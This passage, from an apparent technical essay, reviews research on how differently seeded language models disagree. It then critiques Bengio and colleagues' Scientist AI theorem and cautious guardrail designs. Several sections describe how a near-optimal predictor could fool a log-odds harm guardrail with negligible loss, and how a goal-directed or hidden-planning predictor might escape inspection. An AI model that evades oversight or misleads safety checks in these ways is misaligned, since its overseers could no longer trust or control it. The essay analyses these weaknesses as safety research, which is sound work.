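Z(x) = Σ (q₁(y|x) × … × q_S(y|x))^(1/S)

spread(x) = −ln Z(x)

The spread is zero if all the models agree. It is 0.0055 nats if two models forecast a 0.3 and a 0.4 chance of rain, and 1.61 nats if they forecast 0.01 and 0.99.

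Dividing the geometric means by Z gives a pooled forecast whose probabilities sum to 1. Whichever outcome occurs, the log loss of the pooled forecast equals the models' average log loss minus the spread. The pooled forecast's expected loss can't be below the entropy, so the average spread between trained models is a lower bound on their average excess loss, even if the entropy is unknown.

### Training the same model from different seeds

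A random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was largely stable across seeds, with a few exceptions.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the spread in these models and in others with up to 9.7 billion parameters. They left out Pythia runs with a loss more than 0.01 nats per byte above the median, so the remaining runs had similar losses. They also scaled up the measured spread to correct for the small number of runs. For eight runs of Pythia 410M, the corrected spread was 0.030 nats per byte, or about 0.14 nats per token. With the floor at 0.334, this is 12 per cent of the average excess loss. Across all sizes and families of seed runs, the share was between 5 and 15 per cent, and a lower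 floor would make it smaller.

Most of the excess loss is therefore shared between runs. If the runs were independent random draws from the ellipsoid in the previous section, their errors would be centred on the truth and would cancel in a large pool, so disagreement would account for nearly all of the excess loss. Real runs have the same architecture and training data, so they make many of the same errors. Comparing two runs with different seeds can't reveal these shared errors, just as comparing two predictors that both ignore the dam can't reveal the omission.

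Larger models disagree less. In the public families, a tenfold increase in parameters reduced the spread by 24 to 37 per cent. The excess loss fell faster, so the spread made up a growing share of it. Extrapolating to a trillion parameters gives a share of 17 to 33 per cent at the best-fitting entropy floor. But that floor is uncertain, and if it were below about 0.14 to 0.20 nats per byte, depending on the family, the share would shrink as models grew.

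To see when runs diverge, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained small character-level models that shared the first part of their training and then saw the remaining data in different orders. Their fitted curve implies that sharing the first half of training removes about 63 per cent of the spread. For fully independent runs, more data barely changed the spread once the models had seen about 25 bytes of text per parameter.

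### Infrequent tokens and specialised text

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) followed five seeds at each Pythia size through training and measured the KL divergence between their forecasts at 4,662 positions in held-out text. The runs first became more alike as they learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and about 2,000, they moved apart as they began to use context, then slowly became more alike again. The loss fell throughout, so the forecasts got closer to the truth even while they moved apart. Runs of the larger models came back together faster, but runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

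Runs ended in fairly close agreement where the next token in the text was common, but further apart than before training where it was infrequent. This is less bad than it sounds, because untrained networks agree only in that they all give nearly uniform forecasts. Agreement was also lower for nouns, verbs and adjectives than for words such as "the" and "of", but frequency still had an effect in a regression that accounted for part of speech.

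This fits the theory but doesn't directly test rare inputs. Fehlauer and colleagues grouped positions by the token that came next, and an infrequent token can follow a common context or a rare one. Their results therefore don't separate how loosely log loss constrains predictions for rare outcomes from how loosely it constrains them for rare inputs. Infrequent tokens are also often hard to predict. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues instead grouped positions by difficulty, measured by the entropy of another model's forecasts, and found that disagreement shrank more slowly with model size at difficult positions.

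They also tested whether disagreement between models shows where a model's forecasts are poor, using a stronger model's forecasts in place of the unknown true probabilities. At the largest Pythia size in the test, disagreement explained 35 per cent of the variation in estimated excess loss between contexts, compared with 27 per cent for the entropy of a single model's forecast. For pairs of Qwen models from different generations, the figures were 54 and 10 per cent. Disagreement therefore helps identify poor forecasts, but leaves much of the variation in excess loss unexplained.

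Disagreement could be several times higher on specialised text, such as chess games, chemical formulas, folk tunes and formal proofs. Such text falls somewhere between rare and out-of-distribution input, because the training data may have included some text of each kind.

Grammar tests also show that models trained with different seeds can score similarly overall but differ more on particular tests. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training configurations. The median gap between the highest and lowest seed was 0.02 on a score derived from accuracy, but the gap reached 0.18 for one phenomenon on which the models averaged 75 per cent accuracy. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a language model were within 0.5 points of each other on a benchmark average but differed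 by up to 1.6 points on a test of grammar.

### When the loss improves but coverage gets worse

A lower loss doesn't always mean a model is better at producing good answers. Chen and colleagues trained models on an artificial graph-reasoning task, where they could calculate each model's KL divergence from the data distribution. They also measured coverage, using the share of answers drawn from the data distribution to which a model gives at most 1/N of their probability under that distribution. During training, the KL divergence fell steadily, but coverage sometimes got worse.

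This is possible because KL divergence is an average, while coverage depends on the worst underestimates. Suppose an early checkpoint gives every answer in the data 0.135 times its true probability and puts the rest on invalid answers. Its KL divergence is 2 nats. A later checkpoint gives the right probability to answers that make up 90 per cent of the data, but gives the others only 1/22,000 of their true probability. Its KL divergence is lower, at 1 nat, but even 1,000 draws from it would almost never include any of those other answers.

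Chen and colleagues then measured how often at least one of N sampled answers was correct. KL divergence and coverage predicted this about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N. Choosing a checkpoint through a tournament between candidates also gave better results than choosing the one with the lowest KL divergence.

In the same graph task, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, but the final coverage didn't get worse. A language model with a divergence of 79 nats over 1,000 tokens therefore doesn't necessarily miss most good answers, although natural text may behave differently from this task.

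### Equal accuracy and different behaviour on new inputs

The best-known example of similar models behaving differently comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019). In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, they fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the ordinary test, but accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent on constructed sentences that swapped subject and object, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor".

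All 100 runs started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the fine-tuning data. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that found the successful and unsuccessful models in separate basins of the loss landscape. The successful models used syntax, while the others relied mostly on whether the two sentences contained the same words.

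In 2022, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described a wider problem they called underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently in use. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) places this work in a line of research going back to at least 1989. It also cites a finding that disagreement between such predictors disproportionately affects people from minority groups. That finding concerns cases within the training distribution, where the theory also predicts that low loss only loosely constrains predictions for small groups.

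The BERT result is weaker evidence about log loss because McCoy and colleagues matched the runs on accuracy, which ignores confidence. Classifiers that assign probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 to the correct answer are both right, but their log losses are 0.67 and 0.01 nats. The constructed sentences also came from outside the training distribution, where even the weak limit of ε/m for rare inputs doesn't apply.

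Some differences between seeds are noise from a small test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points across the whole distribution. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variation came from real differences between the trained models. Sampling noise can't explain the range from 0 to 66 per cent on the constructed sentences.

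*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) comes closer to a test of models with equal loss. It compares models from 266 pretraining seeds, each fine-tuned from the checkpoint where its held-out loss was within 0.005 of 0.960. The fine-tuned models still varied widely in how well they generalised. In a separate test of 43 pretraining seeds, each with ten fine-tuning seeds, the pretraining seed explained 74 per cent of the variation.

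No set of starting weights or data order was good on its own. When the experimenters recombined them across ten seeds, a seed's original score barely predicted how well its starting weights did with other data orders, or its data order with other starting weights. The pretrained checkpoints all had the same loss, so their loss did not predict which ones would generalise well after fine-tuning. That loss was not necessarily low, so the checkpoints may not have been near-optimal.

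## Whether near-optimal loss makes a dangerous predictor unlikely

Models with the same loss can behave differently later, so a low loss alone doesn't show that a predictor is safe. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 Scientist AI paper therefore argues that among predictors with about the same loss, so few are dangerous that training is unlikely to produce one.

### What the theorem proves

The argument starts from the training objective described earlier, which is zero at the Bayesian posterior and positive at every other predictor. The designers specify a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight, and add their log-odds guardrail to the predictor. The guardrail withholds an answer if, by the predictor's own forecasts, releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by at least α compared with abstaining.

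The designers choose the threshold α and a limit A on the risk of the whole deployment. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than A, compared with never answering. The probabilities in this definition come from the posterior, so a hazard doesn't count unless the evidence reveals it.

The second limit is necessary because small increases can add up. If α is 1, the guardrail would release an answer that raises the log-odds of H by 0.1. A hundred such answers could raise the log-odds by 10, which would take the chance of H from one in a million to about 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore must assume separately that the exact posterior, behind its guardrail, stays within A.

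Next, they sort predictors into loss bands, each covering a narrow interval of training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks come from random initialisation. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share of any band. The theorem is

chance that training has produced a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

At every step of training, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell. C_bad is the dangerous share in the worst band before training, and R_shell is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share of any band. This product limits the dangerous share of each band, so it also limits the overall chance, which is an average over the bands. If one predictor in a million is dangerous in the worst band, and training multiplies that share by at most 100, the chance is at most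 one in 10,000.

The difficult part is showing that both numbers are small. For C_bad, Bengio and colleagues rely on a rule that training must never reward a predictor for what its answers cause. The dataset is fixed, and nothing that happens after deployment affects the current training run, so training does not directly select for dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by accident if being dangerous is correlated with something that does affect training, such as the curvature of the loss.

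### The argument for rarity

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. Suppose that severe harm to 100 healthy users would take 100 critical replies to each, all of which the predictor wrongly judges safe. If 1 per cent of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the 1 per cent illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, since R_shell is defined as the true share, whatever that is.

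In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) made the same argument using the game of Go. If one move in 100 is good and a game takes 100 moves, random play finds a winning line with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. Go programs still win, because their training rewards winning. Rarity is therefore reassuring only if training does not reward the rare behavior, which is why the rule about consequences matters.

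The paper's appendix also has a geometric version. Treat a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with d dimensions, roughly one per query, and suppose that every direction is equally likely within a band. Suppose also that m of the dimensions matter for the harm. The share of the squared error that lies in those m dimensions then averages m/d, and for any v above m/d,

chance that the share is at least v ≤ exp(−(d/2) × KL(v || m/d))

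where KL treats v and m/d as the probabilities of a yes-or-no event. With a million queries, of which 10,000 matter, the average share is 1 per cent. If danger requires a share of 2 per cent, the dangerous fraction of the band is below 10⁻⁸⁴⁹.

Training can increase this fraction. Bengio and colleagues expect the logarithm of the increase to be on the order of m, because it should depend on the harm and not on the total number of queries. But if the logarithm were exactly 10,000, the fraction would grow by a factor of about 10⁴³⁴³, and the bound in this example would guarantee nothing because it would exceed 1. A larger number of queries would bring the bound back below 1, provided that danger still required 2 per cent of the error.

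### How little loss it takes to mislead the guardrail

A designer could try to protect the guardrail by training heavily on the questions it uses. Bengio and colleagues require these safety queries to have a weight of at least τ in the training objective, but they don't specify the loss on each query. If the loss is KL divergence from the posterior, the earlier bound for a group of inputs applies, and the average excess loss on safety queries is at most ε/τ. With ε = 0.001 and τ = 0.1, this bound is 0.01 nats.

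This solves the problem of rare inputs but not the problem of rare outcomes. Most harm forecasts concern very unlikely events. For these events, log loss hardly limits errors in log-odds, and the guardrail uses log-odds.

Suppose that releasing an answer would raise the chance of H from 0.00001 to 0.0001. The log-odds rise by 2.3, so a guardrail with α = 1 should withhold it. Now let the predictor overstate the risk of abstaining as 0.00004. The apparent rise is only 0.9, and the guardrail releases the answer. This error adds 0.000016 nats on the abstention query and nothing on the release query. (Understating the risk of release as 0.00002 would also mislead the guardrail, but would add 0.000081 nats.)

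If all the safety queries came in pairs like this one, a predictor could make the error on every pair with an average excess loss of 0.000008 nats, less than a thousandth of the 0.01-nat limit. With τ = 0.1, the overall excess loss would have to be below 0.0000008 nats to rule the error out. Even training only on safety queries would raise that threshold to just 0.000008 nats.

A typical member of the near-optimal set can also make this error. Suppose a lookup table has an excess loss of 0.001 nats, and safety queries are as frequent as others. If the excess loss is shared equally, each harm forecast is typically off by about 0.001, which is much larger than either true probability in the pair. Both forecasts are therefore almost entirely error, and their ratio is close to random. If the predictor is drawn uniformly from the set, the guardrail would release the harmful answer about 70 per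 cent of the time.

Even so, 10,000 independent errors, each with a probability of 70 per cent, have a joint probability of only 10⁻¹⁵⁴⁹. At this level of loss, dangerous predictors are rare almost entirely because the harm requires so many independent errors. If ten were enough, nearly 3 per cent of these lookup tables would make all of them.

The guardrail's use of a difference also creates a problem early in training. A network whose log-odds all start near zero gives H a probability of about 0.5 whether the system answers or abstains, so the difference is about zero and the guardrail releases everything. This is probably harmless if the predictor only answers questions, because its answers are all about 0.5 and too uninformative to cause harm, but if it screens a chatbot by the same rule, it approves every reply. Bengio and colleagues mention starting near zero as a protection, which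 it is if the guardrail instead requires the probability of harm to be below a small fixed number.

R_shell is the worst share in any band, so a single band of barely trained predictors like these could make the theorem's bound useless. The appendix avoids this with a sharper bound that weights each band by the chance that training is in it.

The definition of danger also misses increases in probability that stay below a small floor, because Bengio and colleagues replace any probability below the floor with the floor itself to keep log-odds finite. If the floor were 0.001, a deployment that raised the chance of H from one in a million to 0.0009 would not count as an increase.

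### Epistemic caution on average

The paper's argument for accuracy may not fill this gap. A predictor fails at epistemic caution when it assigns high probability to an answer and the posterior doesn't. Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of deployment queries with such a failure goes to zero as training continues, but they assume that the predictor's probabilities converge to the posterior's on all but a vanishing share of those queries.

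Both the assumption and the result concern a share of queries, so they allow failures on rare ones. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may be overconfident on some infrequent queries, and they suggest wide confidence intervals where safety is critical. The paper's guarantees don't cover adversarial queries, such as those from an agent that searches for these mistakes.

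Epistemic caution at level ρ also doesn't cover harms whose posterior probability is below ρ. With ρ = 0.01, a predictor can put the chance of a disaster at 0.000001 when the posterior gives 0.009 and still count as cautious. The result holds for every ρ, but a smaller ρ may require much more training.

### One mistake that produces many errors

The figure of 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ holds only if the errors are independent. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 has learned that steady flattery never harms anyone. If all 10,000 critical replies are flattering, such predictors approve all of them, and the dangerous share is at least 0.1 per cent, however many replies the harm requires. This is compatible with an error rate of 1 per cent on each reply, because at that rate the share of predictors that make every error can be anything from zero to 1 per cent, depending on how the errors are related.

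Neural networks tend to make related errors because they compute every forecast from the same weights. In the geometric version, this reduces the number of dimensions. Suppose a network's errors can vary in only 100 independent ways, one of which matters for the harm. The average share is still 1 per cent, but the chance of reaching 2 per cent is about 16 per cent instead of less than 10⁻⁸⁴⁹.

Experiments with language models are also evidence against the assumption that every direction is equally likely. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that training runs with different random seeds share most of their excess loss. If the shared errors included a dangerous one, nearly every run would have it.

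Bengio and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They state that the exponent that makes dangerous predictors rare can collapse if harmful errors lie along flat directions that contain much of a band's volume. They also argue that if a predictor must make errors that the objective penalises substantially to be dangerous, then dangerous predictors lie far from the posterior and the equal-directions estimate is probably conservative.

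However, log loss has such directions. The ellipsoid of near-optimal predictors is longest in the directions that change predictions on rare inputs and, when measured in log-odds, predictions of rare outcomes. Forecasts of unusual disasters involve both rare inputs and rare outcomes.

One reply to the problem of shared mistakes is that only a mistake aligned with H is dangerous. The objective penalises inconsistency, so a predictor that misunderstood a safety concept would also have to stay consistent across paraphrases, implications and contradictions. This makes some shared mistakes less likely, but it does less to prevent a mistake that is consistent and simple, such as ignoring a sensor.

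The dam-blind predictor, for example, has no goal and coordinates nothing, yet its single omission leads to a disaster whenever a dam fails. Bengio and colleagues place harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes outside the scope of their argument. Their argument that dangerous predictors are rare applies to harms that require many matching errors or very large ones, but a near-optimal predictor could do much of its damage without either.

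### Whether training could favour goal-directed predictors

Another objection is that the best predictors may themselves pursue goals. *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist (a system that chooses its outputs for their effects), because consequentialists are more general than collections of rules of thumb. A commenter replied that the post treats a predictor as an advanced agent trapped in a box and told to predict, whereas developers make predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating.

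The commenter's reply removes one motive for steering the world, since influencing the future can't improve a model's fit to existing data. But a goal-directed model could still arise if it happened to predict the past well. If such models were simpler or more accurate than the alternatives, training would raise their share without rewarding consequences, and C_bad could be large. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues have a similar worry about misaligned solutions that are simpler than aligned ones.

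In the 2025 Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that the prior would favour honest theories without hidden agendas. The 2026 paper adds that a posterior can contain a theory about a malicious agent without being a malicious agent itself. If the evidence supported such a theory, the posterior would assign a high probability to harm from that agent, and the guardrail would become more cautious.

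This argument defends the posterior, but the objection concerns networks that only approximate it. For those networks, the 2026 design requires the system to explain its predictions in ordinary-language statements. The predictor assigns each statement a probability, which is used in both the final answer and training. A hidden plan would then have to appear in the explanations, where people could inspect it, or be stored in parts of the weights that the explanations don't describe.

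Bengio and colleagues concede that the design doesn't fully exclude the second possibility. They argue that a hidden planner would still have to keep making false harm forecasts in a coordinated way, which they describe as high-loss behaviour. That description is doubtful for improbable harms if the loss is KL divergence, because an error of 0.000016 nats can be enough to mislead the guardrail.

The theorem also covers only the predictor. A program that uses the predictor to estimate which of several plans would succeed, and then carries out the most promising one, is an agent even if the predictor has no goals. The 2026 paper leaves the safety of such systems to future work.

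### Testing the assumptions

Bengio and colleagues propose testing the claim that R_shell is small by training many networks from different random starts, recording which loss band each ends up in, and searching those bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many in one band would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it, because the search could have missed them.

For trained networks, the number of runs limits what such a test can show. If 300 independent runs produce no dangerous predictor, the chance that the next run does could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that upper bound to one in a million would take about 3 million runs, none of which produced a dangerous predictor.

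Estimating R_shell is harder, because it refers to randomly initialised networks that happen to have low loss. Scherlis and Belrose's volume estimates suggest that such networks are far too rare for ordinary sampling to find. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics that sample rare energy levels, but existing samplers have had trouble staying within the near-optimal set of large models, as Ji and colleagues found with Pythia-1B.

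Testers also have to recognise a dangerous predictor. Because danger is defined using the exact posterior, they can do this in small artificial worlds where researchers can compute the posterior, but not for a model of the real world.

Researchers could test C_bad separately by taking predictors with similar losses, labelling some of them dangerous by a proxy measure, and checking whether gradients, curvature or the optimiser's state predict the label. If they do, training contains information that could lead it towards dangerous predictors.

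The paper also gives a simpler result that doesn't require C_bad to be small. If the predictor converges to the posterior, the guarded system's risk converges to the risk of the guarded posterior, which the designers have assumed to be acceptable. But this result holds only in the limit, so developers can't use it to decide at what excess loss to stop training.

### Acting on the most cautious plausible theory

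Other proposals keep several plausible hypotheses and restrict what the system does when the hypotheses disagree, rather than relying on training to pick a safe predictor. In the blog post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio says that an AI shouldn't take an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that the action would cause major harm.

Acting on the most cautious forecast can differ greatly from acting on the average. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.001 under theories with a combined probability of 0.95, and 0.5 under one theory with a probability of 0.05. The cautious estimate is 0.5, the highest of these forecasts. The average is 0.026, which is too low if the less probable theory is correct.

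*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee for this approach. The method ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction a of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. If a is below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm does not exceed the highest estimate among the kept theories at any time step. This holds even if the data aren't independent.

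The guardrail was tested in a simulated game with ten possible actions and 1,024 possible reward rules. The game "explodes" if a reward is too high, so the most profitable actions are also the riskiest. A 95 per cent guarantee requires the parameter *a* to be below about 0.00005. When *a* was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When *a* was close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average forecast.

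Even a guardrail that used the true rule allowed many deaths when its threshold was a 10 per cent risk per action. Taking a 10 per cent risk on each of 25 actions gives a 93 per cent chance of dying. The cautious method therefore needs a low threshold as well as a good set of theories.

A system can also hand control to a human when its models differ. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a program that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. It keeps the most probable models of the demonstrator, and its probability of taking each action is the lowest that any of them gives. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the program hands control to the demonstrator. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the minimums are 0.4 and 0.3, so the program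 hands over control 30 per cent of the time. With two models, the probability of handing over control equals the total variation distance between their predictions.

Taking the minimum also protects against rare mistakes. If a plausible model gives a disastrous action a probability of one in a billion, the program takes that action unaided with at most that probability, whatever the other models predict. Cohen and colleagues prove that an event that is very unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator, as long as the true model remains among those kept. But as the event's probability p under the demonstrator shrinks, the upper bound on its probability under the imitator falls slowly, roughly as 1/(log(1/p))³.

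In a small simulation, the program imitated a travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients, starting with 531,441 possible models. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. The theoretical guarantee is far weaker, since it only limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking for help to about 2 × 10⁵⁰ in this example.

Cohen and colleagues name two main weaknesses. The true demonstrator must be among the models, which is often unrealistic, and the designer must choose a cutoff without knowing the true model's prior weight. The limit on requests for help also grows roughly as the fourth power of one divided by that weight.

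These methods can't treat every near-optimal predictor as plausible. With an excess loss of 0.001 nats on a question, a forecast can give an impossible harm a probability of about 0.001, so a guardrail that used the highest such forecast could never certify a risk as low as one in a million. If the question makes up a thousandth of the training distribution, an excess of 0.001 nats averaged over the whole distribution allows a forecast of 0.63 for the same harm, so the guardrail would block nearly everything. The methods have to select plausible theories by the evidence for each one instead of by a tolerance on the average loss.

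Finding the set of plausible theories with neural networks is difficult. Including implausible theories only makes the system too cautious. Bengio's blog post calls missing a plausible one the really serious danger, because the system can then be confidently wrong about harm. Sampling from the network doesn't reveal the omission, since the network almost never generates a theory to which it assigns low probability.

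Training the same network from several seeds doesn't solve this, because if every run has the same omission, the runs won't disagree about it and nothing will trigger a request for help. Bengio suggests using a separate, more exploratory model to search for theories, and making sure the system considers every theory in the scientific literature. The system could then miss a danger only if human theories didn't cover it either.
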